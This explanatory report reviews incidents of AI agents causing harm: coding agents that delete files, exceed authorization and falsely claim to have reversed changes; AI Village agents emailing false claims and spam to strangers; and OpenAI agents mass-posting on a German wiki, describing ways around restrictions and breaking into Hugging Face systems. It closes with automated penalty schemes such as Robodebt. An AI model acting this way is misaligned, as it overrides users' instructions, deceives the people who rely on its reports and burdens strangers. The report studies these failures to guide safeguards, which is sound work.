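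In reports about the harness, some agents got around a restriction by reaching the same result another way. Other reports describe rules that suited one task but not the next. Several harnesses let an agent change anything in the project folder, and agents with that access overwrote credentials and discarded unsaved work. Strict rules can fail too, because users switch them off when they get in the way. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Many of the users who approved everything automatically did so out of approval fatigue, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

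The counts of causes, 218 for harnesses and 168 for models, don't show that harnesses do more damage. They include the 83 weaknesses, in which nobody showed any harm, and such a flaw seems more likely to be in a harness than in one model's behaviour on one day. The harness total also depends on a judgment about which safeguards a harness ought to have. The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, to supply some of the missing ones, so their diagnosis supports the case for their own remedy, though that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

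### 547 failures of coding assistants

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI coding tools and models. They used votes from three language models to select 789 that appeared to describe a safety failure. Three people then read those and confirmed 547, after removing setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs. The two additional readers first labelled test batches, and their agreement with the lead researcher was 0.93 on one batch and 1.00 on the other, where 1 is perfect. The team excluded attacks, so the sample fits the question of accidental harm better than the 290 reports do.

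The paper sorts the failures into 33 types, and one incident could have several labels. In 221 incidents (40.4%), the agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint. It performed destructive operations in 134 (24.5%) and exceeded its authorization in 100 (18.3%). In 86, it claimed to have done something without any evidence that it had. The paper labels this deception, but states that the word describes the output and does not imply intent.

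A single task could produce several of these failures. One developer asked an agent to add to a live web service and told it not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reversed the change, but the change was still there. The agent had also added a software component that did not work on that service, and the crash forced an emergency return to the earlier version.

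Academic research had mostly covered other problems. Al Hasan and Biswas screened 68,816 papers from 22 conferences and journals and kept 185 on the safety of AI-written code, none of which covered destructive operations. Ten dealt with copyright violations, which appeared in only one of the 547 incidents. The researchers acknowledge that counts of papers and complaints are not directly comparable. Much of the earlier work also concerned tools that suggested code and could not delete anything themselves.

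The team rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. They gave 150 incidents a 5, for immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 a 4, for severe harm that people could repair with extensive manual work. Together, these 326 incidents make up nearly 60% of the total. In one incident rated 5, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work during an eight-hour session. This was a serious loss for the developer, who estimated that it affected 23 days of work. But because 5 is the highest score, the ratings cannot distinguish this loss from a greater one, such as a company losing its only database.

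The consequences varied more than those in the collection of file reports. Systems stopped working properly in 411 incidents, data was lost in 170 and security was breached in 101. Another 48 incidents cost somebody money.

In the best-documented financial case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. Six months later, the developer discovered a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

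Most of the other harms in these collections were complete when the agent finished, but this one kept growing after the session ended. A limit on how fast the agent could act would not have helped, but a monthly spending alert might have caught the error within weeks.

It is unclear how common such bills are. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the financial losses mainly to agents that order too much computing capacity, but they applied that label to only two of the 547 incidents, so at least 46 of the 48 losses must have accompanied other kinds of failure. The $2,400 bill shows that an agent can commit its user to months of unplanned spending, but one example is weak evidence that such orders are the main source of losses.

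Bug fixing and setup or configuration together accounted for more than 65% of the incidents. The paper infers that the danger rises with an agent's power to change things. That is plausible, but developers may also ask agents to fix bugs more often than to write documentation. A better comparison is how severe the failures were in each kind of task. Among failures in bug fixing, 65.1% scored 4 or 5 for severity, as did 68.4% of those in setup and configuration, while more than half of the failures in documentation and in optimization scored 3 or lower. So among reported failures, the results do tend to be worse when the agent was changing a working system.

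The two studies seem to disagree about whether models or harnesses cause more incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas traced nine of 15 incidents to the model and six to the software around it, the reverse of the order that Zhong and colleagues found. Differences in how the studies selected incidents could easily explain this. Al Hasan and Biswas dropped six agent frameworks because most of the complaints about them concerned the tool and not the model, which removed many potential harness failures before the count began. They regard their result as preliminary, and 15 incidents are too few to settle the matter.

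Their explanations of why models fail need similar care. They attribute 244 incidents to models ranking the main task above a prohibition. However, GitHub issues rarely include the internal record of a run, so a reader can see that the agent broke a rule but usually can't tell whether it ranked the rule too low or the rule had already dropped out of its context.

### Two recent cases, checked

News reports can make an incident look far better established than it is. For example, in September 2026 a developer blamed Claude Code for the loss of 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The fullest account, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) on the Russian security site SecurityLab, goes through the developer's analysis of what happened.

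The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed the links and erased the working project at the other end.

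The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer said that 7,332 were in the old mirror and the other 48,218 in the live project, so about 87% hit files that nobody meant to remove. By this account, a single script made all the deletions, so a person watching for a long series of suspicious commands would have seen none. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished. The deletions also damaged the local version history, and the developer admitted having no current copy elsewhere.

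Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the project analysed historical stock-options data, but it relies on TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which relies on the developer's deleted Reddit post. The story is credible because the figures are consistent with each other and the mechanism is technically ordinary and resembles the mistake at DataTalks.Club, but it remains one person's account.

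The evidence is weaker for the claim that an AI agent deleted a season of a Swedish television show. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported on 14 October that the claim came from unnamed sources cited in the newspaper Aftonbladet. The sources said the production company gave an agent access to the server that held the finished edit of *The Challenge*, and the agent erased the whole project beyond recovery. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the claim as disputed on the same day.

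*Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4 then blamed human error and a failed backup, and said the show needed a complete re-edit that would delay its premiere until 2027. By 19 October, the broadcaster was denying outright that AI had deleted the series, according to the headline of Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026).

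The lost edit and the delay are well established, but the claim that an AI agent was responsible comes from anonymous sources, and the broadcaster contradicts them. The broadcaster has some interest in how the public explains the loss, but its own explanation, human error and a failed backup, is unflattering too. On this evidence, the case should not be counted as harm by an AI agent.

### The missing denominator

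Even if every report were accurate, a collection of complaints could not reveal how often agents fail. Let S be the number of sessions that people run with a tool, f the share of sessions in which the agent does damage, and q the share of those failures that end up in the collection. The number of reports is then:

R = S × f × q

The researchers know R but not S or q, so they cannot calculate f, the failure rate. Al Hasan and Biswas say they cannot estimate the probability of failure for any type of task.

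The same gap rules out comparisons between products. Zhong and colleagues had 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot. If, to use invented figures, Claude Code had ten million sessions and Copilot one million, and both groups of users were equally likely to complain, there would be 9.7 reports per million sessions for Claude Code and 28 for Copilot. Copilot would then have the worse record despite having fewer reports. With the session numbers swapped, the rates would be 97 per million for Claude Code and 2.8 for Copilot. A popular product with a busy public complaints page will appear often in any such collection, even if it is safe.

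Trends over time are just as uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas's count of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then ranged between 99 and 182 a month for the rest of the year. More people may have been using the tools, or agents may have been failing more often. Labels for agents losing track of earlier instructions or facts fell from 22 in September to 5 in January 2026. The researchers suggest that models with longer contexts may have helped, but they cannot confirm this because the complaints do not consistently record which model was running.

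People are also more likely to report failures that do more damage. If agents wiped 10 drives and wrongly overwrote 5,000 single files, people might complain publicly about half the wiped drives but only one in 500 of the overwritten files. A researcher would then find 5 wiped drives and 10 overwritten files. Wiped drives would make up a third of the collection but only 0.2% of the failures. This effect probably accounts for some of the severity in both studies. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that public complaints lean towards severe and visible failures and probably underrepresent companies that deal with problems internally.

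The two studies are also not independent of each other. Both rely heavily on GitHub and on complaints about Claude Code from overlapping periods, and some incidents may well appear in both. They agree, for instance, that agents often break explicit instructions and then misreport what they did, but part of such agreement may come from using the same posts.

These collections are much better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it happens. One well-documented case can establish that an agent can delete a project through a folder link or lose a rule when the harness shortens its context, and similar reports from several products make it unlikely that one faulty tool is to blame. Security companies' incident counts need an extra check because companies that sell protection benefit when the numbers are high. The counts are most useful as leads to individual cases that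 someone can verify.

Calculating a failure rate would require a different kind of data. Anthropic knows the total number of calls in its sample of tool calls, but it did not establish which ones were mistakes. Researchers who run controlled tests know the number of runs, but they invent the tasks. Companies that operate agents could get closer by checking a random sample of sessions from their own logs for damage, including damage that no user complained about.

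## How do agents send unwanted messages in bulk?

The evidence on agents that write to people comes from a handful of separate cases, and complaints about coding tools add little to it. Few of these cases involved lasting damage. The agents mostly took up the time of people who had never agreed to deal with them, often with messages that looked harmless or even friendly individually.

Four kinds of failure can cause an agent to send unwanted messages in bulk. The agent can write to the wrong people, write something false to the right people, or get stuck in a loop and keep sending messages. It can also pursue a goal that rewards outreach regardless of the burden on recipients, in which case the messages may be accurate and correctly addressed but still unwanted. Checking a single message rarely reveals any of these failures.

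| Failure | Invented example | What a reviewer could tell from one message |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipients | A recall notice for 40 customers goes to 40,000 | Nothing, unless the screen also shows the recipient list |
| False content | A letter to charities names a partner that the sender does not have | That the letter names a partner, but not that the claim is false |
| Loop | A correct reminder goes to the same person 200 times | Nothing, because the first reminder was fine |
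| A goal that ignores recipients | Polite thank-you notes go to strangers | That the note is polite, but not whether the stranger wants it |

### The AI Village emails

The best-documented case comes from AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and email account, and they share a group chat. The organizers set a goal, usually for a week, and rarely intervene after that, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*.

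Earlier in 2025, one of the agents, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. The other agents believed it, and the group wasted more than eight hours on the list, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, though no strangers received anything that time.

That autumn, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. They were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false claims, but only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. That accidental protection disappears once agents get better at finding real addresses.

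The false claims about the benefits tool began after Heifer International, the only charity to answer, declined in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents built on this claim over dozens of emails, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus had received one of the rejections and had understood it. Its stored notes, which it saw at every step, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim.

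In the emails about the puzzle game, Sonnet 4.5 made a false claim from the start, while the other Claude agents stayed accurate for about five to ten emails before they began to invent users and testimonials. None of these false claims came from a misread reply. A person who approved the first five emails and then let the agents continue would have missed most of the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. Tekofsky thinks it may have been the most reliable of the agents, but seven emails are too few for a fair comparison with agents that went wrong after five or ten.

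In November, Tekofsky had not noticed any agent that said it intended to deceive and then did so. The organizers later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. That is about one case per 1,700 summaries, so most of the false claims probably had another cause, though a summary can leave out part of the reasoning.

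On 22 December 2025 the organizers gave ten agents a new goal, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reprints in full. Together, the agents had until that Friday to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could. The goal did not mention email. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

The agents began emailing strangers within hours. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11, mostly to thank programmers and people who work on AI. The running total of acts reached 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. AI Digest's introduction puts the number of emails in the "hundreds", but an AI model wrote the summary and the organizers warn that it may contain errors, so the daily counts are probably more reliable.

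The agents recorded whether their emails had been sent rather than whether recipients appreciated them. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed how Opus emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Three of the agent's sessions ended before it could send the email. In the fourth, it sent the email, checked that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, and recorded the act as complete. The organizers' rule required a sign of appreciation from Pike, which the Sent folder could not show. Another agent, GPT-5.2, even told the education charity The Carpentries that no reply was needed.

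The goal had a weakness of its own, because an unwelcome email added nothing to the score but took nothing away either. Suppose that a recipient appreciates an email with probability p, which adds one act, and that an unappreciated email costs c. The expected gain from sending one more is:

G = p − c × (1 − p)

If c is zero, G is positive whenever p is above zero, so the best strategy is to keep writing to strangers until the week ends. AI Digest's summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business, when the total stood at 157. If p was 1/157, G would have been negative even if c was only one hundredth of an act. Some of the people who never replied may have been pleased, so p could have been higher, but the agents had no evidence of this.

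Pike responded furiously in a public post. Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, wrote back that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied only "Stop."

The organizers then told the agents, in their standing prompt and in the group chat, not to send unsolicited emails. The agents complied, but switched to preparing unrequested contributions to other people's software projects, which strangers would still have had to deal with. Within 40 minutes the organizers had to ban those contributions as well, along with comments on GitHub.

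Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, told Willison that the organizers probably should have changed the prompt when the agents first wrote to charities. The organizers have since added a tool that agents use to request approval for a specific message and recipient. They approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient, because they found that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. Agents may still reply freely to people who contacted them first.

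This test is better than asking whether a message is polite or accurate because it puts the recipient's interest first. But the agents decide whether to use the tool, and when the organizers refuse a request, a prompt tells the agent not to go ahead. Neither step blocks the agent from sending the message.

Tekofsky calls the events existence proofs, not measurements. The emails show that agents can spam strangers without any human asking them to, but not how often any given model would do so. Only one copy of each model ran, with its own accumulated notes, and a second run might have gone differently.

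### Two personal assistants

An assistant that works for one person can also reach strangers, because it sends messages under that person's name. The software engineer Chris Boyd first used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to send himself a news digest at 5:30 every morning, so a fault could have annoyed only him. Then he connected it to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spam to other contacts.

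The hundreds of messages to two people look like the result of a loop, but neither Boyd nor OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, explains the cause in the account The Star published. The messages to other contacts suggest that something also went wrong in how recipients were chosen. Boyd concluded that the software was dangerous and changed its code. Steinberger replied that it was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. That defence does not apply to the contacts, who had not chosen to use OpenClaw and could not have read its guidelines.

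A second case, *Incident 1674* in the AI Incident Database, involved only one email. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that an assistant called Instinct had sent an innocuous message from her account without checking with her first. She disconnected the assistant from her email. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

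The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, describes several emails and reports that the assistant kept reading inboxes after users had withdrawn access. It classes the case as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but undocumented. Stanton's own report is firmer evidence, and it describes a single message. Still, an assistant that can send one email without approval can usually send a thousand. SC Media reported that Instinct also connects to messaging apps and calendars.

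### Mass posting on a German wiki

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) summarizes the findings of the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers who rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

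The agents had timed tasks that required them to look things up on the web, and they used the wiki to pass each other answers and links. Some posts described ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Nobody had asked the agents to post anything, and the posts were not addressed to the site's human users. As with the acts of kindness, the agents were rewarded for succeeding at the task and not penalized for the trouble they caused strangers.

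The agents first posted successfully to the German wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, and the agents responded by putting up backup pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers infer OpenAI employees discovered the activity and shut it down. The timing makes that likely, but OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it found out.

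Over those 30 days, the agents posted about 570 times a day under more than 3,700 names. They averaged fewer than five posts per name, so a limit of ten posts per account would have had very little effect. Network addresses were a much clearer sign of the activity, since about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Blocking such a large cloud service would shut out legitimate users on a busy site, but a wiki with two edits a year could have blocked it with almost no effect on legitimate users.

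Outside DSEwiki, the agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa, according to Fortune (2026). They also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote a user's access key into a public log. Even the edits to the chemistry wiki, though far fewer than 17,000, are a burden when one teacher has to find and remove them.

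OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident until reporters and researchers had made it public. In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, OpenAI said it had seen the incident as another instance of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) of a kind already described in its research. That may be how its researchers saw it, but the moderator who was deleting the pages needed to know whose agents they were and how to stop them, and a general research finding did not provide that information.

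### OpenAI's notices to other organizations

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began searching its old records for other organizations its agents had affected. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 of them, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

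OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed an organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its systems or services. It prefers to notify in doubtful cases, such as when it is unclear whether the organization meant the data to be public. It sorts the cases into five groups. One is "agent spam", its term for agents posting on other people's websites, and the other four cover different ways of getting into systems or data.

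OpenAI says a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed" or that anyone's system was compromised. *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, describes all the notices as concerning unauthorized activity, which is probably too strong for some of them given OpenAI's policy on doubtful cases.

The total is also a poor measure of spam, because it combines unwanted posts with the other four groups and some spam may never have led to a notice. Thirty edits on an open wiki do not strictly meet either criterion. They bypass no security control, since anyone may edit the wiki, and they do not take the site offline. However, OpenAI evidently counted at least some posting.

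OpenAI's search through about 50 petabytes of records is slow and costs more than half a million dollars a day. It proceeds month by month, with AI models narrowing down the results in three passes before people look at individual cases. In June, agents accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies in unauthorized ways. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and told the four bodies between 10 and 24 September. A notice that arrives three months later can help an organization check its systems, but it is too late for a moderator trying to stop a flood of posts.

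### Why messages are hard to contain

Sending a message can't be undone once someone has read it, whereas a deleted database may still have a copy somewhere. A correction can repair a false belief, but it takes up more of the recipient's time. Public posts are easier to remove, but if each deletion took ten seconds, a moderator would need about 47 hours to clear 17,000 posts one by one.

Each recipient usually loses very little time. Binksmith told Willison that he expected the Christmas emails to waste little time overall, and at one minute each, 157 emails do take less than three hours in total. But the burden on a recipient depends on how many agents write to them. A programmer who gets one such email a year from each of 1,000 agents loses almost 17 hours, although each operator is responsible for only one minute of that.

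Agents may well concentrate on the same people, because they choose famous names. On Christmas Eve, Haiku wrote to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript. On Christmas Day, Opus listed both men as possible recipients of its next email, even though the organizers had told the agents to avoid working on the same thing and the two agents shared a group chat. Agents from different companies would have even less coordination.

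Bulk messages also do little harm to the person who runs the agent. Jer Crane quickly learned that his database had been deleted because his own business stopped working. Mass thank-you emails don't disrupt the sender's systems, and most people who receive one ignore it. In AI Village, the agents discovered Abramov's complaint almost three days after the first email, and until then they took silence as encouragement.

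Willison argues that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Businesses have sent automatic receipts and reminders for decades without much objection, but the recipients have usually dealt with the business before. His argument is strongest for first contact with someone who has no connection to the sender, and AI Village's approval rule covers nearly the same cases.

### Controls on outgoing messages

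The simplest control lets an agent draft messages but leaves the sending to a person. It works very well against loops, since 500 drafts in a folder disturb only their owner. The autumn emails from AI Village would have produced about 30 drafts per working day, which a person could check in an hour at two minutes each. That person would have had to look up Heifer's actual replies to recognize that the claims about the charity were false, so a draft should come with the evidence for its claims. The agent's token must also lack permission to send, because otherwise the control depends on the agent following an instruction not to send.

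**Delayed sending.** A mail system can hold each message for a set time, during which someone can cancel it. If an agent sends r messages an hour, the system holds each one for T hours, and someone stops the agent and empties the queue after t hours, then the number delivered is:

N = r × (t − T) if t is greater than T, and otherwise zero

If an agent sends 20 messages an hour and each is held for an hour before delivery, stopping the agent after three hours means 40 messages arrive instead of 60. Gmail's undo button works for at most 30 seconds, which is long enough to catch a typing error but rarely long enough for someone supervising an agent to step in.

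A longer delay before sending also postpones complaints from recipients, who gave the warning in the AI Village case. In such cases, a delay helps only if someone on the sender's side checks the queue.

Sending to a small group first allows complaints to surface before the message goes to everyone else, but the group must be large enough to produce at least one. If one recipient in 50 would object, a first batch of 20 has about a 33% chance of drawing a complaint, while a batch of 100 has about an 87% chance. Many people who dislike a message never say so, which lowers the odds further.

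An agent that answers customers needs to send many messages but seldom needs to write to strangers, so a cap on the number of new people it can contact can be very low without interfering with its work. Such a cap would not have protected Boyd and his wife, because neither was a new contact. A messaging agent therefore also needs a limit on how many messages one person can receive in an hour.

A cap on new recipients has to cover all of an operator's agents together. A limit of five a day would have cut Haiku's 24 emails on the first day to five. But if each of the ten agents in AI Village had its own limit of five, they could still have written to 200 strangers in four days, more than the 157 acts they had recorded by then.

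Mail providers restrict large senders, but their thresholds are far above the volumes in these cases. Google's rules for bulk senders, which took effect in February 2024, apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must prove that the mail comes from them, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google Workspace, which the AI Village agents used, has generally allowed each paid account 2,000 messages a day. Haiku's 24 emails were about 1% of that limit. Ten accounts could have sent a total of 20,000 messages a day within their limits.

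These rules suit companies that send the same newsletter to everyone. An agent can write a different, personal email to each stranger, and the industry hasn't agreed on whether that is spam. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* compares two leading definitions. Spamhaus, which tracks senders of spam, objects to any substantially similar email sent in bulk without permission. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse, focuses on deception, such as using several accounts to get around limits or faking signs of interest from readers.

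Andrew Bonar, who wrote the comparison, thinks the Christmas emails broke both sets of rules. He counts the agents' checks of their own Sent folders as faked interest. That part of his case is weak, because the checks showed the agents whether an email had gone out and gave mail providers no false signal about its readers. His objection to the lack of consent is much stronger. However, a mail provider can count the emails an account sends but can rarely see whether the recipients asked for them, which the operator is in a far better position to know.

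## What goes wrong when automated systems penalise people in bulk?

A wrongful penalty can do far more harm than an unwanted email, because it can take away someone's income or business. Enforcement actions take something away from a person or organization because they supposedly broke a rule or weren't entitled to it. For example, a platform suspends an account, a government cancels a grant or demands repayment of a benefit, or a security team cuts a device off from the network. The people affected often have to prove the decision wrong while they go without the account or the money.

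The largest documented failures came from software much simpler than an AI agent. A fixed rule applies the same calculation to everybody. A classifying model only sorts people or documents into groups, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". An agent can choose which evidence to look up and then apply the penalty itself.

| Case | What singled people out | Who or what applied the penalty |
|---|---|---|
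| Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings, 2013–2015 | Fixed rules | The same program, with an investigator involved in some cases |
| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | A fixed rule | Mostly the same program |
| Facebook and Instagram bans, 2025–2026 | Classifying models, user reports and human reviewers | Meta's software or staff |
| US contracts and grants cancelled in 2025 | A language model that classified documents | Officials |
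| SENTINEL-RL, a security design from 2026 | An AI agent | The agent for reversible steps, a person for the rest |

None of the well-documented cases from 2026 clearly shows an agent penalising many people by its own choice. But an agent with the same powers as the older systems could still repeat their mistakes.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that sounds accurate can still penalise mostly innocent people when few people break the rules. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 5,000 of them break its rules. A detector catches 95% of the violators, which is 4,750 accounts, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000, which is 9,950. If the platform suspends every flagged account, only about 32% of the 14,700 suspended users broke the rules.

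In general, let b be the share of accounts that break the rules (the base rate), s the share of violators that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent accounts that it flags. The share of penalised users who are guilty is then:

g = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If there were 50,000 violators instead of 5,000, the same detector would correctly flag 47,500 of them and wrongly flag 9,500 innocent accounts, so g, the share of flags that are correct, would rise to 83%. With 5,000 violators, the platform could raise g to 90% only by cutting f, the share of innocent accounts flagged, from 1% to about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

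A company can therefore report either a very low or a fairly high error rate for the same decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram, but at about one in ten of the items Meta removed. Both figures cover content, not accounts. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so even the lower rate could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion items.

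### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and to set the penalties. In many cases, the state spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly across its 13 weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have earned wages while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

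The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the program alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the state reversed 85% of those decisions. The program had passed the other 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the state reversed 44% of those. In total, it reversed about 44,100 cases, or 70%. The fraud allegations from those two years involved 49,910 people.

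The program may have referred a different kind of case to investigators, so the two rates do not prove that investigators halved the errors. But a 44% reversal rate is very high for decisions that involved a person. One reason the agency gave was its use of averaged wages. Partway through the review, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that these accounted for 72% of the reversals by then in cases with some staff involvement. An investigator who accepts the averaged figure as evidence will confirm the program's mistake.

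The state had punished tens of thousands of people for fraud it could not prove, but a reversal did not always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaging unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do, so a few guilty people probably benefited.

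Appeals offered little relief at the time. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That August, the agency stopped making fraud decisions by computer alone. In January 2017 a federal judge halted collection from anyone with a fraud finding from that period until staff had reviewed the case, according to the Associated Press (2017).

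The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement, for a much smaller group, won final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). That was more than eight years after the computer-only decisions ended. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covered people whom the state had forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it had taken, without a chance to present their side. The claimants' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, counted just over 3,000 of them in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*.

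### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with income reported for a whole year. From about July 2015 to November 2019, a scheme later known as Robodebt took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits. If the average was higher and the person could not explain the gap, the government demanded money back.

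A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no work and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income while claiming. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation attributes A$6,500 of undeclared income to the fortnights when she earned nothing. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply.

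barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the official inquiry's overview, which compares the scheme with the checks it replaced. Tax records had previously prompted about 20,000 manual reviews a year, of the files with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer looked through the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. From September 2016, the new system sent out 20,000 notices a week. Its designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible and deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters.

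The scheme treated people who didn't reply much as if they had admitted the debt. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people who were sent a letter made contact, and many of the letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The inquiry thought that earlier manual reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money for those years. When the government extended the check to 866,857 mismatches, it therefore added many weaker cases, in which an honest explanation was more likely.

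The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). It later refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts total repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure must include debts the government cancelled before collecting them, because the money it collected and the two settlements add up to only about A$1.34 billion.

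SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the latest robodebt compensation, an average of A$3,800 each before deductions. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says those who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028. The court referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

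A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that Robodebt was not technically an AI system and said the inquiry's message was that a human needs to be in the loop. The lack of one only partly explains what went wrong, because people who knew about the problem kept the scheme going. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other misled the Ombudsman investigating the scheme.

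### Bans on Facebook and Instagram

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts, often over supposed child sexual exploitation. *Angry, confused and worried about police*, a BBC News article, reports that more than 500 of them contacted the BBC. Meta admitted to an error affecting Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. However, it frequently reversed bans when the BBC asked about them.

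The case of a former London teacher whom the BBC calls Ryan shows how unreliable the decisions could be. Instagram banned him in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the ban in June and upheld it. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologized and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience, he lost the account again, along with his Facebook account. The Facebook account came back two days later.

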